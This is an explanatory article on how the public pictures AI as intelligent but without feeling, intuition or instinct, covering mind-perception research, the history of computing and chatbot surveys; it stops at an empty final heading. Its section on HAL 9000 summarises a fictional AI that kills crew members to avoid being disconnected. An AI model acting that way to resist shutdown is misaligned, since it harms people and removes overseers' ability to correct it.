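# How the public pictures AI minds: intelligence without intuition or instinct

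## What are intuition, instinct and a model of a mind?

Many people picture artificial intelligence (AI) as better than humans at reasoning and calculation but lacking feeling, intuition and instinct. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study this picture because it may affect how far people trust AI systems, how dangerous they think the systems are and what rules they want for them. For example, a woman might use a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers in ordinary language, to help with her tax return. Without having tested either assumption, she expects it to know tax law better than she does, but not to notice when a friend's message hides that the friend is upset.

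Both come from her mental model of the chatbot. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, used to predict what it will do. In 1983 the design researcher Donald Norman described mental models as "what people really have in their heads and what guides their use of things" (quoted in the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models*). Such a model can be badly wrong and still guide use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example from work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on people who received nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. Users with a background in computer science, or with long practice, saw the answers as errors and carried on. Novices saw them as a sign of autonomy (the capacity to act and set goals without direction from others), found them uncanny and grew fearful of AI in general.

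Mental models draw on lay beliefs, the everyday assumptions of non-specialists. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), from University College Dublin, examines one such belief, that AI decides by reason. Some psychologists call all of a person's beliefs about how intelligent systems work and behave a "Theory of Machine". In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that the name echoes "theory of mind", which people use to guess at one another's thoughts and feelings.

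Mind perception is the usual term for crediting a being or a machine with mental abilities such as thinking, remembering or feeling pain. People do this with animals and fictional characters as well as robots (Thellman et al., 2026, *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*). Anthropomorphism is broader and includes attributing any human quality, such as a gender or a friendly manner, to something that is not human. Neither requires sincere belief. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that a person can treat a clock or a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require a brain.

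### Feeling, intuition and instinct

People who call AI cold or mechanical may mean that it has no feelings, no intuition or no instincts. These are different claims, because feelings, intuition and instincts can each occur without the others.

A feeling is an experienced state, such as pain, fear or pleasure. Someone who turns nostalgic on hearing an old song has a feeling, but has made no judgement and was not born attached to the song. An intuition is a quick judgement reached without conscious step-by-step reasoning, as when a chess master glances at a position and sees a promising move. This ability takes years of practice, and the master may feel nothing in particular while using it. An instinct is an inborn drive or response, such as self-preservation. A newborn baby grips whatever touches its palm without making a judgement or needing to feel anything about the object.

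Everyday speech blurs the distinction between intuition and instinct. A "gut feeling" is usually an intuition. Collett's *Thinking Fast*, an article on a consultancy's website, uses "instincts" for the rapid decisions of athletes and emergency workers, which depend heavily on training. A survey respondent who agrees that AI "has no instincts" may therefore be thinking of hunches, so the answer is little evidence of what they believe about inborn drives.

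Noticing that a friend is upset takes intuition, but not necessarily feeling. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), uses almost the same case, noticing that a friend looks tired or angry, as an example of intuition. A good con artist spots distress quickly and may feel nothing about it. Confusing intuition with feeling could therefore lead people to conclude wrongly that a machine without feelings can't notice distress.

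### Two accounts of intuition

Psychologists often define intuition by its contrast with deliberation, which is slow, conscious, step-by-step reasoning. The two-system account, which Daniel Kahneman did much to popularise, assigns intuition to System 1 and deliberation to System 2. System 1 operations are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, while System 2 operations are controlled and effortful, and use up limited attention. Kahneman and Klein give examples of System 2 operations such as multiplying 17 by 24 and filling in a tax form.

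System 2 also monitors the answers that System 1 produces, though often carelessly. In a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes seconds, yet about half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the intuitive wrong answer, and at somewhat less selective universities the share reached 90%.

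Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI research, explained intuition as a use of memory. A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein quote him as saying that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". His evidence came from chess, where he and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Klein later found something similar among fire commanders. They usually thought of a single option rather than comparing several, imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they saw a flaw. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and at first could not say how.

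The two accounts agree on most points, though Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on intuitions that go wrong, and Klein on intuitions that go right. Both accept Simon's definition for skilled intuition, which they place within System 1. They also agree that it should be trusted only when the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's hunch about a share price probably fails the first, since the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

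Fast answers that rest on no skill are harder to explain as recognition of learned patterns. People who are told that Julie read fluently at the age of four readily guess that her university grade average is about as impressive, although early reading is a weak guide to university grades. They have answered an easier question instead of the hard one. Such an answer comes as easily as an expert's, and people cannot tell by introspection whether their own answer rests on skill.

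The choice of definition matters a lot when the subject is a machine. On Simon's account, a machine has intuition if it has learned patterns and can retrieve the right one on cue, and it doesn't need feelings. The System 1 description is harder to apply, because it is unclear what "effortless" or "involuntary" would mean for a computer program. Most survey respondents have read neither account and answer from their own folk theory. Oktar and Lombrozo study that folk theory in *Deciding to be Authentic*, and they stress that their hypotheses concern how people think about intuition, whether or not people are right about how the mind works.

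### Agency and experience

The two scales researchers most often use for perceived minds, agency and experience, come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel. Gray and colleagues asked volunteers on a website to compare pairs of characters from a set of 13 that included a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities. The team then used factor analysis, a technique that groups capacities when characters who rank high on one also tend to rank high on another.

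Agency covered seven capacities: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience covered eleven: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pleasure and pain, is therefore only part of experience. Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, since a chatbot that makes excellent plans on request could score high on agency without setting any goals of its own.

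Emotion recognition, which the survey described as "understanding how others are feeling", belongs with agency, although it also tracks experience to a lesser degree. The taxpayer's doubt about her friend is therefore mainly a doubt about the chatbot's agency. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) lists emotion recognition's loadings, which show how closely it tracks each scale, as 0.83 for agency and 0.54 for experience.

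None of the 18 items is about intuition. Those on hunger and fear come close to instinct, but they concern *feeling* hungry or afraid, not having an inborn drive to eat or flee. A low experience score for a machine therefore indicates that people doubt it can feel, and researchers who cite such a score as proof that people think AI lacks intuition are overstating the evidence. The two-part scheme also has critics, and *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) argues that it is premature.

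### How researchers measure beliefs

Pollsters ask a sample that resembles the population a fixed question, then estimate how many people in the population would give each answer. Polls are the right tool for finding out how common a belief is, but they reveal much less about why people hold it or how they understood the question.

Gray and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of characters on a five-point scale, from "much more this one" through "both equally" to the same phrase for the other character. Their data therefore rank the characters against each other but do not show how much pain, for example, people think a robot feels in absolute terms. The 2,399 completed surveys came from people who had followed links from psychology websites; 64% were female, 78% were white and the average age was 30. Such a sample can show which capacities people tend to group together, but it is a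 poor basis for estimating what share of the public holds any particular belief.

Interviews let people use their own words, so they are well suited to finding out what is in a mental model. However, samples are usually small, and people often cannot report accurately why they judged as they did. Good interviewers work around the second problem by asking about particular incidents. The researchers who studied the neonatal nurses did this and identified a set of warning signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

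Other researchers watch what people do, for instance whether they take a machine's advice. This is a common way to study algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does as well or better. Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it doesn't reveal the belief behind it. A person may reject advice because the machine seems heartless or because it was wrong last time.

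To learn what causes a belief, researchers run experiments that vary a description and hold the rest constant. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study beliefs about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI were divided into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

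The researchers assigned participants to videos at random. If participants had chosen for themselves, people who already regard chatbots as friends would probably have picked the companion video. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a difference too large to be explained by luck must come from the videos. Viewers of the companion video did credit LLMs with more mental capacities. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, which suggests that viewers were not merely repeating what they had just heard. It appeared again among 604 new participants in August 2025. These results don't show whether one short video still has any effect a month later.

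### The size of an effect and its cause

A statistically significant result is one that would rarely occur by chance if there were no real effect. With enough participants, even a trivial difference can be significant, so researchers also report an effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around their average.

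Chen and colleagues also asked how human-like LLMs are. Viewers of the companion video gave an average of 2.62 and the other participants 2.15. The confidence intervals around those averages imply a standard deviation of about 1.24, which gives

*d* = (2.62 − 2.15) / 1.24 ≈ 0.38.

The statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb is that an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A randomly chosen companion viewer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen other participant about 61 times in 100, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no effect. The video raised ratings a little, but both averages are well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people still thought LLMs quite unlike humans.

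Mediation analysis tries to identify how a cause produces its effect. Suppose half the participants in an experiment read that an AI system has feelings, and this raises perceived threat, a survey measure of how harmful people expect AI to be. The researchers suspect that the text does this by making people believe the system has feelings. They estimate how much the text raises that belief, say 1 point. They also estimate how much perceived threat rises with each point of belief among people who read the same text, say 0.3 points. The product, 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, is the indirect effect. If the text raises perceived threat by 0.4 points in total, the belief appears to account for three quarters of the increase. Researchers can use the same calculation to link perceived threat to support for oversight, meaning rules and human checks on AI that range from disclosure and human review to audits, slowdowns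 and bans.

The weak point is the 0.3, because people were randomly assigned to read the text but not to believe it. Anxious people might both credit machines with feelings and expect harm from them, so the two answers would rise together even if neither caused the other. Fear might lead people to see a mind in the machine, rather than the other way round. Or the text might make the system seem more powerful as well as more sentient, and people might be afraid of its power. All of these would produce the same figures, so a mediation result alone is a reason to suspect a cause but doesn't prove one.

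Researchers can test whether a suspected middle step is a cause by varying it directly. Oktar and Lombrozo suspected that people favour intuition for certain decisions because they want those decisions to be authentic, that is, to reflect the true self. In their early experiments, people recommended intuition for the decisions where an intuitive choice seemed more authentic, but this pattern could have had other causes. So in two further experiments, with 177 and 526 participants, they varied how important authenticity was to the decision, and the recommendations changed with it.

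## Where did the idea of the clever, unfeeling machine come from?

The idea of a machine that is clever but unfeeling is older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In it, the manager of a robot factory boasts that his products are highly intelligent but have no soul. Twenty-five years later, journalists wrote mainly about the intelligence of the first electronic computers, and mostly critics pointed out that the machines felt nothing.

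### The "giant brains" of the 1940s and 1950s

In February 1946 engineers at the University of Pennsylvania demonstrated ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer, to the press. It added 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds. A real shell would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target, and human calculators would have needed about three days to do the sums. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed mainly the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. Reporters called it a "magic brain" and a "mechanical Einstein". The New York Post wrote that ENIAC wouldn't mind the baby yet, but that little else could stop it.

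Several people who knew ENIAC well objected to this language. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that it did not replace original thinking. He explained to a school pupil that a calculating machine can do arithmetic but not algebra, so a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, complained to the London Times about the phrase "electronic brain", but newspapers kept using it. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* puts more of the blame on the engineers, because they presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine and kept the six women who operated it out of sight. Mauchly's remarks don't fit well with the claim that the engineers presented it as intelligent, but a machine with no visible operators looks as though it works by itself.

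Some experts liked comparing computers to brains. Berkeley defended the comparison to general readers in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949), where he likened the machines to a brain "if it were made of hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves" (quoted in Infostory's *This Day In Information*, 2010). *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021) traces a similar myth, of a machine that could perfectly simulate the cognitive faculties of the human mind, through two magazines from the 1950s to the early 1970s.

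Feeling entered the debate as a reason to doubt that machines could think. Geoffrey Jefferson, a British neurosurgeon, argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Soon afterwards the philosophy article *Can Machines Think* cited his lecture and observed that people usually reserve the word "thinking" for beings that also sense, feel and will. Someone who accepts both arguments can still believe that computers calculate superbly, which leaves them with roughly the picture many people hold today, of a machine that calculates but doesn't feel.

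Office workers had a more practical worry, that computers would take their jobs. Penn State describes cartoons of the period in which a boss tells an employee that the firm has an electronic brain to do the thinking. The business-machine industry eventually ran a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy jobs.

Later surveys found traces of the "giant brain" idea. Martin lists surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people agreed, for example, that computers can think like a human being. In a Canadian survey (Government of Canada, 1972), 53% felt there was almost no limit to what computers could do, but only 14% felt that computers could think the way humans can. At least 39% must therefore have seen computers as almost unlimited without believing that they could think like humans. Women in Montreal in particular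 saw the computer as a very impersonal machine. About a decade later, *A survey of attitudes toward computers* found that Australian respondents worried that computers would have dehumanising effects and would control their lives. None of these findings concerns intuition or instinct.

### HAL 9000 and Data

*The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain* describes how film computers modelled on the brain can do complex reasoning and often speak in a stilted or monotone way. The best known is HAL 9000, from Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, beats an astronaut at chess and speaks in a soft, even voice. When two of the crew suspect a fault and plan to disconnect it, HAL kills one of them and three others who are in hibernation. The survivor, Dave Bowman, then shuts HAL down piece by piece while it calmly tells him that it is afraid.

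HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is less clearly unfeeling than its reputation suggests. Early in the film, an interviewer asks Bowman whether HAL has emotions, and Bowman replies that it acts as if it does but that nobody can really know. HAL also seems to want to survive, but it is unclear whether this is an instinct, since HAL could be protecting itself only to finish the mission.

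Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), calculates far faster than his crewmates and for most of the story has no emotions at all. He is loyal and gentle, and he regards his lack of feeling as a shortcoming. He paints, keeps a cat and practises jokes, hoping to become more human. Unlike Data, his brother Lore, an android by the same maker, has emotions and is murderous.

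A viewer of *2001* might conclude that cold reason makes a machine deadly, while a viewer of *Star Trek* might conclude that giving it feelings does. Both would probably expect a machine to be better at reasoning than at feeling.

### What Dreyfus and Weizenbaum said machines could not do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a machine could be generally intelligent without intuition. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* attacked the assumption behind most AI programs of the time, that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. To apply a rule, one must first judge which facts in the situation matter. If a second rule settles that, a third must settle how to apply the second, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and long familiarity with their surroundings, so what matters stands out to them.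 A chess master notices at once which part of the board deserves attention and then works through the moves one by one, but the chess programs Dreyfus criticised did only the second step.

Intuition was central for Dreyfus because he thought deliberation depends on it. In his view, a machine without intuition might do well in games with fixed rules but could not cope with everyday life. This conflicts with the popular picture, in which intuition is an extra that a brilliant machine happens to lack. Dreyfus also said less about feeling than people who cite him as a critic of "cold" machines might suppose.

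Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already replied to an earlier paper by Dreyfus. In the reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (online at Daily Papert), he accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm exists because he could not imagine one. In 1967 an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus. Papert's objection is strong against claims about all possible machines but weaker against claims about programs that consist of explicit rules. Whether neural networks, which learn from examples, have something like intuition is a further question.

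Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was more concerned with what machines *should* do. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that even if a computer could produce a judge's or a therapist's decisions, people should not give it those jobs, because it takes no part in human life and so has no basis for compassion or wisdom.

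ELIZA is also a counterexample to the picture. The program was neither clever nor sympathetic, but some users confided in it anyway.

### Turkle's interviews

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, was among the first to study in detail how ordinary users thought about computers. For *The Second Self* (1984; MIT Press reissue, Turkle 2005), she interviewed children, college students, engineers, AI scientists, hackers and owners of personal computers. She used ethnographic and clinical methods, watching people use the machines and talking with them at length. *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?* reports that by the late 1990s she had observed and interviewed hundreds of children.

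One of their toys was Merlin, an electronic game that played noughts and crosses. It usually played perfectly, but its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes. Robert, aged seven, saw a friend win with a certain trick, tried the same trick and got only a draw. He called Merlin a "cheating machine". Turkle's explanation is that children can see how a clockwork toy works when they open it, but can't learn this from a chip, a battery and some wires. They turn to psychology instead, asking whether the toy knows things, has feelings or cheats.

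This changed how the children defined people. The Independent's *They Are Our Future* summarises the argument in terms of "nearest neighbours". Children used to compare people with dogs, cats and horses. Pets have desires too, so children saw speech and reason as distinctively human. Computers seemed to reason as well, so when children began comparing people with computers, they chose feeling as the difference instead. Turkle heard something similar from adults. Many granted that simulated thinking might be a kind of thinking, but insisted that simulated feeling is never feeling.

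Turkle's interviews are good evidence of how people reasoned, and the argument from neighbours explains why someone with no theory of machines might settle on feeling as what sets people apart from them. The interviews cannot show how common this reasoning was, because she did not draw a random sample. She also had no comparable interviews with the same children from before they met computers, so her account of the change over time is partly a reconstruction.

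### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Newsweek had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM wrote on its website for the match that Kasparov used feeling and intuition while Deep Blue was incapable of either. But Kasparov had written after a game in 1996 that he sensed a new kind of intelligence across the board, and in 1997 he found one of the computer's games so human that he suspected a person had intervened.

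IBM could describe Deep Blue as pure calculation because the machine examined about 200 million positions a second. That approach works much less well for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250. To look six moves ahead without skipping anything, a program must examine

35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion positions in chess, and 250⁶ ≈ 240 trillion in Go.

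At Deep Blue's speed, the chess search would take about nine seconds and the Go search about two weeks. Real programs skip many moves, but the difference remains large. Expert Go players had also long explained their moves by saying that a position felt right. Many people therefore thought of Go as a game of intuition before any computer played it well.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its developers had trained one neural network on the games of strong human players to suggest promising moves, and another to estimate who was winning. These networks let the program search only a small part of the possibilities. Commentators understandably called this intuition. The program seemed to pick out good moves as an expert does, it had learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules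 for good play, and nobody could fully explain its choices.

Commentators found the most famous move of the match, the 37th of the second game, beautiful and unlike anything a person would play. *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI* (Johanssen and Wang, 2021) follows the media scholar Paolo Bory in reporting that AlphaGo chose the move *because* a human would have played it only once in 10,000 times. DeepMind instead explained that the figure was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, and that AlphaGo played it despite this estimate because its search rated the move highly.

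Bory also found suspicion and conflict throughout the stories about Deep Blue, whereas the later stories about AlphaGo gave the program human qualities such as beauty and trust and treated AI as a partner for people. The word "intuition" is part of this friendlier coverage.

### "Artificial intuition" in technology journalism

Johanssen and Wang studied how journalists portray human beings when they write about AI that acts intuitively. They searched Google in 2019 and 2020 for phrases such as "artificial intuition" and, from the first four pages of results, kept articles from 2016 to 2019 that discussed the subject for more than 300 words. This gave them 29 articles, and they discuss seven in detail.

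Some of the writers treated intuition as a component that engineers can add to a machine to make it more flexible and human. One suggested that a gut feeling may be just "a bunch of variables" outside a person's awareness. He also argued that AI suits intuitive decisions because it isn't conscious and so has no bias. This is wrong, since a system can learn bias from its data without being conscious. Articles about games presented machine intuition as better than human intuition. A piece on DeepStack, a poker program, attributed its "so-called intuition" to millions of practice games and said it used mathematics to handle bluffing. Johanssen and Wang conclude that such articles make AI look more human and people look more like machines.

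Their own standard for intuition is demanding. Drawing on psychoanalysis and cultural theory, they treat intuition as something a person feels and that comes from that person's own life, including its traumas. A computer fails this standard almost by definition. The journalists' comparison is less foolish by Herbert Simon's standard, which treats intuition as recognition.

The sample also limits what the study can show about the public. It included only articles that discussed artificial intuition, so it can't be used to estimate how often journalists describe AI as lacking intuition. A search of LexisNexis, a newspaper database, for "artificial intuition" from 2012 onward found no articles. Readers of ordinary newspapers had probably not seen the phrase, even if they had read that AlphaGo was intuitive.

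### The "AI effect"

The reaction to AlphaGo also led the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin to run an experimental test of an idea close to Turkle's. They had noticed that people discussing the program's victories soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. They suspected that people who feel less special change their idea of what makes someone human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments by Santoro and Monin, who listed 20 attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. They checked this division with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, with a small gap for the shared attributes and a large one for the rest. Participants rated humans higher even at "doing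 computations", contrary to the assumption that people always rank machines higher at calculation.

About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and they found it again when they only told participants that AI was improving. Their four experiments included nearly 5,000 participants in total, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

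They had also predicted that readers would downgrade the attributes people share with AI, but this did not happen. People who read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as other people did. In Turkle's account, feeling replaces reason as the mark of a person, but in these experiments feeling and the other distinctive traits became more important without reason becoming less so. The experiments may have been too brief to produce the larger change, or Turkle's interviewees may have been answering a different question. Asking what makes people special, rather than what is essential to being human, encourages answers that exclude machines.

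The list of distinctive traits includes culture, humour and spirituality as well as feeling. It does not include intuition or instinct, so the AI effect does not show that people give those two more weight when machines improve. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day would still feel threatened.

People do not always respond to machines by emphasizing how humans differ from them. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines display social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a more human-like mind and then judge actual people, particularly employees, to be less human. When the machines had abilities that no human could have, people again saw humans in contrast to them. Machines might therefore seem more like people as they get better at conversation, but less so as they get better at calculation.

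### Did fiction cause the picture?

Many researchers suspect that films taught the public what to expect of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, remarked in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that with robots everywhere in industry and films, most people thought AI was much more advanced than it was. His remark is plausible but based on observation rather than measurement.

HAL and Data appeared too late to have created the picture. Jefferson's lecture came almost twenty years before *2001*, and the belief in power without human thought that appeared in the Canadian survey likely came from the press. Earlier fiction could still have contributed. Čapek's robots came before ENIAC, and one newspaper in 1946 called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein", so at least some reporters drew on fiction to describe a new machine.

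Martin believes the headlines of 1946 were a major factor in how people saw computers for decades. Her evidence is that later survey answers resemble the headlines. They do, but she has no survey from before 1946 and no group of people who missed the coverage for comparison. She also cites earlier research that treats the press as a contributing cause of public attitudes rather than the primary one.

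Turkle's work and the AI effect suggest another explanation, which is that people compare themselves with whatever seems most like them and stress the differences. Novelists and screenwriters would do this too, so fiction would express a contrast that people already tended to draw, and make it memorable. But the children Turkle studied had probably seen the robots of *Star Wars*, and everyone in Santoro and Monin's experiments had grown up with fictional machines, so neither group shows what people would think without that influence.

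An experiment could partly separate the two explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *2001*, some episodes about Data or a film with no machines in it, then ask separate questions about feeling, intuition and instinct, both immediately and several months later. Chen and colleagues' short videos about language models shifted beliefs a little, so a two-hour film might do the same. But most adults already know what HAL is like, so another viewing may have little effect. Surveying children before and after they first see such films, or comparing regions where a popular series was broadcast in different years, would be more informative. If children credit machines with reason but deny them feeling before they have seen any of these stories, fiction is probably not the main cause.

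## Which mental abilities do people credit AI with?

Most people credit AI with some ability to think and little or no ability to feel. They said this about a robot in 2007 and much the same about ChatGPT in the 2020s. But their views are less clear-cut than the popular picture of an intelligent machine without feelings. Many people are unsure whether AI feels anything, and those who compare machines with adult humans usually rank the humans higher at thinking too.

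### Where the robot fell in 2007

Gray and colleagues, who introduced the scales of agency and experience, asked people about 13 characters. The only machine was Kismet, a robot from MIT with a movable face. The others were a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and the respondent. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs of characters.

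People rated the robot Kismet as having moderate agency and almost no experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that its agency was rated between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's. People rated God similarly, with a great deal of agency and little experience. So people can imagine a mind that plans without feeling even when they are not thinking about machines.

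Volunteers also thought that characters who scored higher on agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and that it would pain them more to harm characters who scored higher on experience. They would presumably give a robot like Kismet some of the blame for an accident but not mind much if somebody damaged it.

The evidence for agency as a separate scale is weaker than its later fame suggests. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, so the characters differed mostly along one dimension. The team also averaged each character's ratings before the analysis, which left 13 data points for sorting 18 capacities. An analysis that small could easily miss further dimensions.

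### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey and got the same two scales. They object that the survey shows how people sort characters, which may differ from how they sort mental abilities, the question people cite it for. A volunteer who compares 13 characters on joy thinks about how a dog differs from a robot, but never about whether joy goes together with pain.

Weisman and colleagues turned the task around. In their first study, 405 online workers in the United States each rated either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In their fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. They did this fieldwork in the winter of 2015–16, and all four studies produced the same three groups of capacities:

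- **Body:** hunger, pain, fear and tiredness, along with free will.
- **Heart:** guilt, pride and embarrassment, along with telling right from wrong and understanding how others feel.
- **Mind:** seeing, hearing and remembering, along with making choices and working towards a goal.

On this account, people think a robot has a mind but neither a body nor a heart, so "moderate agency, little experience" poorly summarizes how they see robots. Participants readily agreed that a robot can see and can sense temperature, which are kinds of experience, but denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which are kinds of agency.

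On the 2007 scales, understanding how others feel belongs mainly with agency, so someone could easily deny that a chatbot has feelings and still trust it to notice a friend's distress. Weisman and colleagues found that this ability goes with guilt and pride instead, which suggests that people who think a machine has no emotions would also tend to doubt that it understands anyone else's.

One of their results comes close to the popular picture. In the first study, "doing computations" had a loading of −0.73 on the body group, so participants who thought an entity could feel hunger and pain tended to think it computed badly. But they rated only beetles and robots, and the loading may reflect little more than the fact that beetles eat and robots compute. With 21 entities, it shrank to −0.40. People do seem to associate calculation with having no body, though less strongly than the first figure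 implies.

*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also identifies three dimensions, but different ones: affect, moral and mental regulation, and interaction with reality. This model keeps feelings in one dimension and splits the other abilities into two. A machine could score high on dealing with the world and low on governing its own conduct, and a single agency score would hide the difference. Ladak and colleagues list other models with one dimension and with five. If the one-dimensional model is right, people mainly judge how much mind a thing has, and a machine that thinks but doesn't feel doesn't fit well with how they normally judge.

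None of these models came from ratings of chatbots. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults in May–July 2023 how far current large language models have each of 14 capacities. Its analysis again produced three groups of capacities. One included thinking analytically, being rational and being friendly with humans. Another included seeking power, having motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals. The third contained only experiencing emotions and having feelings.

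Friendliness had a loading of 0.85 on the group with rational thought and only 0.02 on the group with feelings. People apparently regard a chatbot's friendliness as a skill, like analysis, and not as a sign that it feels friendly. The group with power-seeking is closer to instinct than anything in the 2007 list, but its items concern goals and motives, which a system could acquire in training or from its owner, rather than inborn drives.

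### How people rate chatbots

Ladak and colleagues compared the widest range of real systems. They recruited 975 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The study covered 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them on four questions from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency, defined as how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. The other two measured experience, defined as how far it can feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

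An adult human scored 94 for agency and a rock scored 4. The AI systems all scored below an ant, ranging from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. They scored lower for experience. Jennie had the highest score among them at 17, compared with 97 for an adult human, and ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reported a study of 529 people at an online psychology conference in October 2025. On a factor he calls Thinking, participants rated ChatGPT higher than infants, animals and robots, but not higher than adults. On Experience, they rated it lower than everything except robots.

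The two studies agree about feeling but seem to disagree about intelligence, since ChatGPT ranks below an ant in one and above animals in the other. This is probably because they used different questions. An ant carrying food home is visibly working towards a goal, whereas ChatGPT waits for someone to type, so a person can believe without contradiction that ChatGPT thinks better than an ant but has less purpose of its own. A low agency score on the questions about plans and self-control is therefore weak evidence that people consider AI stupid.

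Stone also varied how a news story described language models. Some participants read human-like metaphors and others read computational ones, but this made no difference to the mental capacities they ascribed to the models. Chen and colleagues, however, shifted such beliefs with short videos that presented the models as companions. The disagreement is probably not due to chance. If half of Stone's participants read each version and all of them rated ChatGPT, his study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.24, and the companion video had a larger effect on perceived human-likeness, about 0.38. Videos may work better than news stories, or hearing what a chatbot is for may influence people more than a journalist's metaphors do. Stone's result comes from a conference poster, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that news coverage has no influence.

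### Does anyone think that AI feels?

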